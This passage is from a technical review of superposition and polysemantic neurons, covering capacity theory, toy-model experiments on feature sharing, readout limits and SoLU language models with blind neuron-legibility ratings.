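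In this calculation p applies to all six features at once, and the fixed variance makes rare features larger when they occur. At p = 0.01, for example, each nonzero value is +10 or −10. If we fixed the size of the nonzero values instead, a feature's importance in the formulas would shrink in proportion to p. In real data, rarer features can therefore interfere less when they share neurons, but they may also contribute less to the loss and so be easier to ignore.

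### How much depends on the assumptions

The conclusion that interference does little harm depends on the features being independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that when features tend to occur together, overlap between them can even help a network reconstruct them.

The quadratic activation affects the exact boundaries more than the overall pattern. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and GELU and found the same general shape: features switched abruptly between ignored and fully represented at mild sparsity, and changed gradually at high sparsity. However, in the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which reconstructs its inputs instead of computing a sum of squares, six features in three dimensions could overlap even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The values 1.88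 and 2.43 are therefore specific to the quadratic model.

The theory also describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Small networks can end up with mixed neurons even when they have enough neurons for every feature.

### Overlapping directions and rotated directions

A feature with a full dimension doesn't necessarily have its own neuron. Capacity depends only on dot products, which don't change when every direction is rotated together. The quadratic model's output doesn't change either, because the sum of the neurons' squares is the squared length of the vector they form, and rotation preserves length. Nothing in the model therefore favors lining features up with neurons.

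A neuron can therefore respond to several features either because their directions overlap or because the directions are at right angles but rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the earlier 45-degree example. If the directions overlap, so that wᵢ·wⱼ isn't zero, at least one neuron must have a nonzero weight for both features however the axes are rotated.

The theory of capacity explains why features overlap. Their alignment with the neuron axes must have another cause, such as the privileged basis that ReLU creates. High capacity is therefore necessary for a fully clean set of neurons, but not sufficient.

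How the directions overlap also affects how many features each neuron mixes. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when a network uses all of its capacity, the features fall into groups, and each group occupies a subspace at right angles to the others. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, with a capacity of 2/3 each. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, with a capacity of 1/2 each. These add up to 3, the number of dimensions, so the network uses all of its capacity.

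If the neurons line up with these groups, one neuron responds only to the two coin features and the other two respond only to the three hand-game features. A typical rotation makes all three neurons respond to all five features without changing any feature's capacity. Small groups therefore make it possible, but not certain, that each neuron mixes only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, so its neurons mix many features whichever way the axes point.

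*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the budget argument directly to neurons. Its model scores each feature by how cleanly the feature's most dedicated neuron isolates it, and the benefit grows logarithmically with that score. Making a noisy neuron somewhat cleaner therefore helps more than making an already clean one nearly perfect. Unlike capacity, this score changes when the feature directions rotate, so it is a closer measure of legibility.

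### When there is room for every feature

In the quadratic model, equally important features all receive the same capacity, D/N, whenever k is above 3. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) reports a different result for the reconstruction model used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. That model compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions with a linear map, then reconstructs the list with the transpose of that map, a bias and a ReLU. The compressed layer has no activation function, so the results concern its dimensions rather than neurons as defined here.

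In one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow models, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the models got wider, the first group grew until it included every feature.

The change comes from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature produces an error that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it causes interference, which shrinks as the width increases. With A for the average number of active features, the two costs become comparable at a critical width that grows as:

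A log(N/A)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives about 265, which must be multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the features vary. Well below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to A and changes little with width. Well above it, the loss grows roughly as A² and halves when the width doubles.

Even the narrow models represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues explain why giving each dimension to a single feature can't be optimal here. When features are rare, representing another feature in the direction opposite to an existing one always lowers the loss, for the same reason as in the two-feature example.

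The difference from the quadratic model probably comes from the ReLU readout. A negative bias removes weak signals along with the interference, so a feature with only a little capacity would be of little use. Giving some features enough capacity to be useful and others none can therefore be better than dividing it equally.

Guo and colleagues also varied how often features occurred. In one experiment, the most common of the 10,000 features was about six times as frequent as the rarest. The more frequent features gained directions first as the width increased, and they took up more of the available space and had less interference. Representing the rarest features required a greater width than before, but the overall loss was lower. This fits the earlier suggestion that frequent features need cleaner directions, although word frequencies in ordinary text are far more uneven than in this experiment.

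Some evidence suggests that the critical width matters beyond synthetic data. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of small models trained to imitate a language model. The loss reached a floor in models narrower than a threshold, which scaled in the same way as the critical width. Guo and colleagues' own theory treats interference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which ignores the finer arrangement of the directions.

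### Reading a shared feature back

Storing a feature is useful only if later layers can detect it, which can be impossible if too many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features represented by vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart in a plane. If all three features are active at the same strength, the vectors add up to zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one where none is active.

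*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a ReLU readout can identify which features are active, assuming that each feature is either 0 or 1. One example has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair of directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7.

We check for a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's vector with that feature's direction. The feature contributes 1 if it is active, and every other active feature adds or subtracts 1/7. With three active features, an absent feature gives at most 3/7 and a present one at least 5/7, so a threshold between those values always gives the right answer. With four active, an absent feature can give as much as 4/7 and a present one as little as 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination.

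The readout still identifies many larger combinations correctly, because the positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with six active features. They also show that, for suitable arrangements, the readout almost always succeeds on randomly chosen combinations if the number of active features is below a limit of order D/log N. Guaranteeing success on every combination requires a much lower limit, which grows only in proportion to the square root of D.

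Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that better directions can't remove this worst-case limit for linear readouts. To recover every combination of A active features to a fixed accuracy, the width must grow almost as fast as A², so doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. A slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector needs only about twice the width for the same doubling. An ordinary MLP neuron reads the stream by adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout, which doesn't significantly improve the limit.

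Neurons that read overlapping features from a layer don't have to be polysemantic. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the weights that read it. Suppose "happy" is stored along (1, 0) and "cat" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A neuron with input weights (0, 1) responds to "cat" and ignores "happy", while one with weights (1, −1) does the opposite. A neuron's weights need to be at right angles to the features it should ignore, but the features themselves can overlap. When there are more features than dimensions, weights can't meet this condition perfectly for all of them, but a negative bias can remove the small leftover responses if few features are active at once.

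## Small networks trained on known features

Capacity theory describes the best possible arrangement of features. To see which arrangements training produces, researchers train small networks on artificial data whose features they chose.

### Directions in a layer without an activation function

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generated lists of feature values. Each value is zero except with probability p, when it is a random number between 0 and 1. With x for this list, W for the linear map that compresses it and h for the result, the reconstruction model described earlier is:

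h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the sum of the squared errors for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other 15. As p fell, it stored more features in overlapping directions, and the overlap gradually spread from the less important features to the most important ones. Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the top five at every value of p.

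To see why the ReLU matters, suppose that only feature i is present, at a strength of 1. Without a ReLU, the overlap between its direction wᵢ and the direction of an absent feature j causes an error of (wᵢ·wⱼ)², whether the overlap is positive or negative. With a ReLU, the error is:

ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now causes no error, and a bias of −0.1 also removes any positive overlap up to 0.1. Errors still occur when several features are present together, which becomes uncommon as p falls.

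These results describe directions in h rather than neurons, because h has no privileged basis. We can measure how much two features overlap in this network, but the number of features on each coordinate isn't meaningful.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with h = ReLU(Wx), which gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. It had ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. These networks were hard to optimize, so for each value of p they trained 1,000 and examined the one with the lowest loss.

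| Probability p | Neurons with a single feature | What the other neurons represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | – |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Three features across two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | Five features across three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | Six features across four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | Eight features across five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | Each feature on a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs, so in the last row each feature has its own pair. Each neuron belongs to four pairs and so responds to four features. When one feature is present, the two active neurons together identify it, but neither does alone.

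The rows differ only in how often features occur, yet they range from all monosemantic neurons to all polysemantic ones. The middle rows contain both kinds, as layers in real networks do.

One weakness of this version is that copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made every bias positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without biases, networks with enough features produced the same effect by averaging over many features.

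Elhage and colleagues then chose a task that does need the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, and the network had separate input and output weights. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature takes two neurons, so a network with 40 neurons can handle 20 features without any of them sharing a neuron. They gave the network 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before, and judged by eye how much the neurons mixed features.

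At p = 0.3, every neuron represented one feature. At 0.1, a few were slightly mixed, and at 0.03, a small group of neurons each represented many unimportant features. By 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic. As p fell, the neurons for the most important features tended to be the last to become mixed, which is consistent with the capacity theory.

Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. This would make their strongest activations look cleaner than their weaker ones, as is often the case in language models.

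Elhage and colleagues worked out how one network used such a neuron. In their illustration, the neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. When B is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and adds only 1/4 to A's. When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. Another neuron cancels this by pushing B's output below zero, where the final ReLU removes it. Sharing the neuron therefore interferes little with A's output and mostly with B's.

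### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues tested simple cases in their basic network. When two features never occurred together, training tended to put them in opposite directions. When they always occurred together, the network put them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, it kept only their sum, in a single direction.

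One network had ten dimensions to represent two sets of ten features. The features in a set always occurred together, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. Almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. If neurons in larger models follow the same pattern, the features that share a neuron should mostly be ones that rarely occur together.

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on word occurrences in Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word is a feature with a value of 0 or 1. The features are known exactly, as in artificial data, but they occur together as they do in real text.

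Before the final ReLU, the network's estimate for word i is:

|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is noise when features are independent, but it can carry useful information when they are correlated. For example, suppose two words always appear together and each has a weight of 1/√2 on the same single dimension. When they appear, the estimate for the first word gets 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from what would otherwise be interference from the second, which adds up to exactly 1.

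This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared weights in the example add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own full-length direction. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total by Prieto and colleagues' argument is about 1,000 when the network relies on correlations and about 10,000 when it stores each word at full length and filters out the interference. Weight decay, a common training method that continually shrinks the weights, therefore favors using correlations.

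The trained networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by category, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

The data probably explain why these results differ from the earlier ones, in which training kept correlated features apart when it could. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the features in a set appeared together but their strengths varied independently, so a shared direction would have lost information about the individual strengths. In the word data, fairly few dimensions capture much of the variation.

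Neither experiment measures whether neurons are legible, because the hidden layer has no activation function, but the results do affect how legible we should expect neurons to be. Overlap among related features may harm legibility less than the same amount of overlap among unrelated ones. For example, a neuron that responds to "December", "Christmas" and "snow" mixes several features, but a person could still describe it in a few words.

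### Equal loss, different neurons

The networks so far had fewer neurons or dimensions than features, but Jermyn and colleagues used 1,024 neurons for 512 features. They multiplied the list of feature values by a fixed random matrix to produce an input of only 64 numbers, so the features overlapped before they reached the neurons, much as they might in a crowded residual stream. The network had one ReLU layer and had to recover all 512 feature values. Each feature was present on one input in 64.

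Jermyn and colleagues trained several copies of the network with different learning rates (the size of each update to the weights). All reached the same loss, but those trained with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons, by the strict cut-off of 0.999 on the ratio described earlier. In the run with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. The 513 monosemantic neurons made up about half of the layer. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features.

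Training used fresh random data at every step, so memorization can't explain the difference. Jermyn and colleagues lean toward the view that the solutions are separate minima of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them. Their evidence is that the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss had levelled off.

#### Why the bias matters

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron at zero until the signal from its feature stands out from the interference. In one network, the neurons began to respond when their feature's strength passed about 0.4. When features were a quarter as common, there was less interference, so the threshold fell to about 0.3.

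A single ReLU neuron allows only one bend in the relation between a feature's true strength and the network's estimate. The features with two neurons weren't stored redundantly, because the second neuron allowed another bend. With both, the network could ignore weak signals, respond steeply to intermediate ones, and follow the true value closely for strong ones.

Jermyn and colleagues next tried to produce monosemantic neurons by starting all the biases near −1. At that value no neuron fires, so there are no gradients and training can't begin. They added weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly pulled them toward zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to before. For this to work, the starting bias had to be below roughly −√p (−0.125 when p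 is 1/64). When it started closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly.

An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' activations to the loss, gave similar results at its best setting. But its strength needed tuning, because a penalty that was too strong hurt performance and one that was too weak left more neurons mixed.

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons. The group had 33 neurons in the network with 32 inputs, 65 in the one with 64 and 130 in the one with 128. Together these neurons computed a simple, almost linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to the strength of its feature, although no one could describe them individually by listing the features that activate them. Using more than about 64 neurons doesn't improve a linear function of 64 inputs, which explains the size of the group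 but not the small excess.

#### More neurons and rarer features

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell as neurons were added until there were more neurons than features, after which extra neurons mostly made the representation cleaner. The effect of starting with negative biases also depended on width:

| Neurons, for 512 features | Effect of negative starting biases on the loss |
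|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | None visible |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The *share* of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature, although longer training might have raised it in the widest networks. Wider layers also need more computation. To reduce it, Jermyn and colleagues removed many of the connections at random, but the loss rose so much that dense networks did better with the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts layers, which run only some of their neurons on each input, are another way to add neurons while limiting computation.

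Jermyn and colleagues found that more frequent features made neurons more polysemantic, which looks like the reverse of Elhage and colleagues' result. Monosemanticity was highest when the feature frequency p was about 1/32, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained when p reached 1/4.

The two networks face different problems. Elhage and colleagues' network receives each feature on its own input but has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Sharing neurons causes little interference when features are rare. Jermyn and colleagues' network has plenty of neurons, but the features are already mixed together in 64 input dimensions. At p = 1/4, an average input contains 128 features, twice the number of dimensions, so the network can't recover them exactly, and a neuron tuned to one feature receives too much interference from the others. A real MLP layer could face both problems, since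 it has a limited number of neurons and the stream it reads from may hold more features than dimensions.

Monosemanticity also fell when features were very rare, because the network learned these features slowly and the biases had drifted back toward zero before it learned them. Slower weight decay gave more monosemantic neurons.

#### A harder task

Jermyn and colleagues also had networks with 2,048 neurons compute absolute values from compressed inputs. On this task, the more monosemantic solutions had a *lower* loss, but they were harder to reach. Several networks that started with negative biases still ended up largely polysemantic. Reaching the more monosemantic solutions reliably also required a high learning rate or slower weight decay. Jermyn and colleagues think the harder task takes longer to learn, so the biases pass through the useful range too soon. A language model learns many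 things at different speeds, so it would be difficult to choose one schedule for all of its biases.

### Sharing by accident

Jermyn and colleagues' low-learning-rate networks were polysemantic despite having enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, by Lecomte and colleagues, describes one way this can happen. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each feature happens to connect slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. If training strengthens that connection and removes the rest, the neuron ends up representing the feature. Two unrelated features may start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, which may then end up representing both.

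They demonstrated this in a network that reconstructs its input much as Elhage and colleagues' basic network does, but without biases. It has n features and m hidden coordinates, where m ≥ n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at a strength of 1. The hidden layer has no activation function, so its axes would normally be arbitrary, but an L1 penalty on the activations distinguishes them from other directions. "Neuron" here means a coordinate of this layer, and its value can be negative.

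#### How one neuron wins

Let wᵢₖ be the weight connecting feature i to neuron k, and λ the strength of the penalty. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, the size of the weight changes at the rate:

(1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢₖ| − λ

The first term comes from the benefit of representing the feature and is proportional to the weight. The second comes from the penalty and is the same for every nonzero weight. A weight therefore grows if it is larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) and shrinks if it is smaller.

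This threshold rises during training. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.1 when the squared length of the feature's direction is 0.9, and 0.5 when the squared length is 0.98. As the direction approaches full length, more of its weights fall below the threshold and disappear, until only one remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

If two features have the same strongest neuron and their weights have the same sign, each feature makes the network report the other. This error puts pressure on both weights, and at least one soon falls to zero. If the signs differ, the output ReLU separates the features perfectly, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number. No error then pushes the features apart, so the neuron stays polysemantic.

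The expected number of such neurons follows from a short calculation. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing a strongest neuron and a 1/2 chance of having opposite signs there. The product is about n²/4m. For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 |

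Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the counts followed the formula fairly closely. Adding neurons lowers the count, but slowly. A network with 256 features would need about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected count down to one.

Intervening during training might take fewer resources. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training for a few more steps. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. They didn't test this idea.

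#### How far the mechanism extends

The setup makes it unusually easy for features to share a neuron, because no two features appear in the same input and so they never cancel each other. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was plausible and worth testing, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together.

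This form of sharing also depends on the type of neuron, because it needs one that can be strongly positive for one feature and strongly negative for another. A ReLU neuron can't do that, but a neuron in a SwiGLU layer can, so gated language models might be more prone to this sharing, though none of these experiments tested a gated layer. Lecomte and colleagues point out that sharing could also be harmless for other reasons, for example if the surrounding context always shows which of two features is present.

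The L1 penalty plays a different role here than in the other experiments. Elhage and colleagues report that adding one to their networks easily removes superposition but raises the loss, and Jermyn and colleagues used one to make neurons cleaner. Here it also concentrates each feature on a single neuron, which makes most neurons cleaner than a random rotation would. But it acts on each feature separately, so two features can still end up on the same neuron.

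Large models don't usually have such a penalty, so something else would have to create the competition between neurons. A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, identifies noise in the neurons as another cause of the same phenomenon. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) found that adding noise to a network's inputs makes its activations sparse across many tasks, architectures and activation functions. With ReLU, part of the reason is that a neuron with a strongly negative input stays at zero when noise shifts that input slightly. Noise therefore favors neurons whose input stays well below zero unless they have something to detect. This can make neurons fire less often, but it doesn't ensure that each one detects only one thing.

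### Comparing activation functions

Toy experiments provide limited evidence about activation functions. The clearest difference is between networks with an activation function in the hidden layer, which gives that layer a privileged basis, and networks without one. Comparisons among different functions are informal. They come mostly from side experiments in preliminary reports, and the researchers didn't tune each function equally.

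Jermyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with GELU and again obtained highly monosemantic networks, but the starting bias mattered more than with ReLU, where any sufficiently negative value worked. With GELU, the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, just below the input at which GELU reaches its minimum.

They aren't sure why that value works best, but it makes sense that GELU has a preferred scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input by ten, its output is also ten times larger. GELU is close to ReLU for large inputs and close to a straight line for very small ones, so the neuron's behavior depends on the size of its inputs. Jermyn and colleagues recommend starting with weights small enough that the bias dominates.

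They also tried SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons more legible, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results. Their work therefore gives no evidence for or against it.

The activation function at the output affects how well a network can recover overlapping features, which is a separate question from whether its neurons are legible. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyzes Elhage and colleagues' basic network when it is very large and all its features are statistically alike. The network's loss then depends on the individual weights only through their overall statistics, and its performance is close to the best among several recently proposed designs. A more sophisticated output function may therefore help little in that setting. But the hidden layer still has no privileged basis, so we can't infer from this result which function would make neurons legible.

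### When too little training looks like sharing

Rare features cause a practical problem for all of these experiments because they seldom appear during training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated Elhage and colleagues' basic experiment with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions. Since there are as many dimensions as features, a fully trained network should give each feature its own dimension, however rare the features are.

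After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions when p was 0.05, and about 82% did when p was 0.01. When Bal trained the same networks for 8,000 steps, the sharing disappeared and the loss fell to almost zero. The shorter runs had stopped too early, because at p = 0.01 a feature appears as often in 1,500 steps as an always-present feature does in 15.

Undertraining can seriously mislead, because the theory predicts that features share neurons more when they are rare, and undertraining produces the same pattern. Training until the loss stops falling is a sensible precaution but may not be enough. When Jermyn and colleagues gave features very unequal frequencies, like those of words, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly levelled off. They suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute too little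 to the loss for the improvement to show.

Bal also found that the usual measure of sharing, which estimates how much of a dimension each feature occupies, was misleading for a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. Every feature scored about 0.08, and Bal's procedure treated scores below 0.1 as a sign that the network might have dropped the feature. But the network was representing all of them, since the feature directions had an average squared length of 1.40. Dividing 20 dimensions equally among 160 features gives each only 0.125 of a dimension, so scores should be low when every feature overlaps slightly with many others.

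### What known features leave out

In most of these experiments, the loss measures how accurately the network recovers each feature or a simple function of it. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, and mixed neurons can reduce that loss, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues argued about the models described earlier. Jermyn and colleagues' finding that neurons can be clean without increasing the loss therefore applies to a task where separating the features lowers the loss.

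The researchers also decide what counts as a feature before training starts. Their networks have one hidden layer, and the features are given as a list of numbers. In a large model, later layers build features from earlier ones, some features may be special cases of others, and nobody has the full list. A ratio of 0.999 has a precise meaning for 512 known features, but the same neuron might look less clean if someone split one of those features into ten narrower ones.

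Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy results carry over to real networks, though they find some agreement. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. They suggest that later layers detect more complex features, which occur less often and so interfere less when they share a neuron. This fits their toy results, but besides a shortage of neurons, polysemantic neurons could also result from accidents of initialization or from stopping training before the network has learned its rarest features.

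A researcher can tell these explanations apart in a toy network by adding neurons, changing the random starting weights or training for longer. Doing the same with a large language model would mean paying to train it again. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether researchers could tell from the trained weights alone why two features share a neuron.

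## Language models trained with sparser activation functions

Several research groups have trained language models that differ mainly in the activation function of their MLP layers. These models learn from real text with the usual next-token loss, but nobody has a list of the true features, so the value of each comparison depends on how well it measures legibility.

### SoLU and competition between neurons

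Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU, the softmax linear unit, so that a feature spread over many neurons would come out weaker than a feature on a single neuron. They started from GELU, which is close to x·σ(1.7x). The sigmoid there depends on one neuron at a time. They replaced it with a softmax, which compares each neuron with all the others in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fractions that multiply the neurons add up to 1, so a neuron with a large value takes most of the total and leaves little for the rest.

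| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two inputs have the same length, but the concentrated one keeps 95% of it and the spread one keeps 25%. In the last row, the two large values shrink the small ones almost to zero. A real layer has many more neurons, which shrink each value further. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with all the others at zero, a neuron needs a value of about 8 to keep half of it.

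The first SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but they performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a common type of normalization, between SoLU and the down projection.

#### Why the LayerNorm undoes part of the change

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list's entries and divides by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry, which we can ignore here.) If we multiply every entry by the same positive number c, the average and the standard deviation both grow by a factor of c, so c cancels:

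LN(cv) = (cv − c·mean(v)) / (c·sd(v)) = LN(v)

The softmax denominator is a number of this kind, because every neuron in the layer has the same one. Writing S for it, and exp(x) for the list of exponentials:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN((1/S) · x ⊙ exp(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

The model therefore computes the same function as one that uses x·exp(x) without a softmax. The softmax denominator changes only the values that researchers read before the LayerNorm.

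The same cancellation can restore a feature that SoLU has suppressed. In the table below, the first input is a feature on one neuron, the second is a weaker feature spread over two neurons, and the third is their sum.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

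After SoLU, the concentrated feature is about seven times as long as the spread one. LayerNorm then gives them the same length, so the next layer receives the spread feature at full strength when it occurs alone. When both are present, the spread feature almost vanishes, and its second neuron differs from the inactive ones by only 0.01. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features. Features on single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no single neuron dominates.

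Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of SoLU and ordinary models, from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters. With the LayerNorm, each SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but there was no consistent difference on the other tests.

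The researchers took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that superposition helps language models, since it came once features spread across neurons could get through again. But some of the gain may have nothing to do with superposition. They had originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and SoLU without it shrinks most values drastically.

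### Rating the neurons blind

Elhage and colleagues measured legibility by comparing SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, from one layer to 64. The raters, who were among the paper's authors, judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation. A neuron passed if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

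| Layers | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 35% passed | About 60% passed |
| 64 | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A gap of roughly 25 points at four sizes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9-point gap at 64 layers could be. For the same reason, we can't be sure that the benefit shrinks in the largest model.

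The researchers suggest two reasons why SoLU's effect might weaken in larger models. The first is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes. But that should also have lowered the pass rate of the ordinary 64-layer model, which was about the same as that of the smaller ordinary models. The second is that something about depth or optimization weakens the effect.

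The size of the gap also depended on the rater. Two raters passed about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the third passed about 20% and 60%. In discussions afterwards, the third rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations.

The SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm, which could by itself have made neurons more legible. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU and rated 60 of its neurons. Its pass rate was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. The normalization may account for a large part of the improvement, although 60 neurons are too few to say how much.

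In the one-layer SoLU model, we can check a neuron's description against its output weights as well as its top examples. No later layers process the neuron's output, so its column in the down projection shows almost directly which next tokens it makes more or less likely. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered that of common English words, as we would expect if the description were right.

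The researchers' informal impression was that SoLU helped most in early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. Some neurons in small models also seemed to split into several in larger ones. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers (which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F), while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in a hexadecimal number. A neuron can therefore be legible in a small model and still combine features that a larger model separates.

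#### Looking below the strongest activations

If the LayerNorm lets spread features through, they should show up as weak, unrelated activations after it. One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He took about a thousand examples with a range of activation strengths before and after the LayerNorm, and sorted them by whether they fitted this pattern. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and he was not blinded, but the effect was large. The researchers had the same impression from various other neurons.

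Someone who reads only the values before the LayerNorm could therefore conclude that a neuron is clean even though the next layer receives a much messier signal. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues describe SoLU as a trade-off that makes some features easier to read and probably makes others harder to find.

They later became more pessimistic about the ratings. They had hoped that a neuron with consistent strong activations would usually be monosemantic overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly when a design, like SoLU, pushes large activations to be consistent. The ratings are good evidence that SoLU makes a neuron's strongest activations more consistent, but they don't show whether the layer as a whole became easier to understand.

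### Why one neuron at a time isn't enough

SoLU only encourages sparse firing, but Bricken and colleagues still got polysemantic neurons when they let only one neuron fire at a time. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and predicts one set of next-token probabilities for each state.

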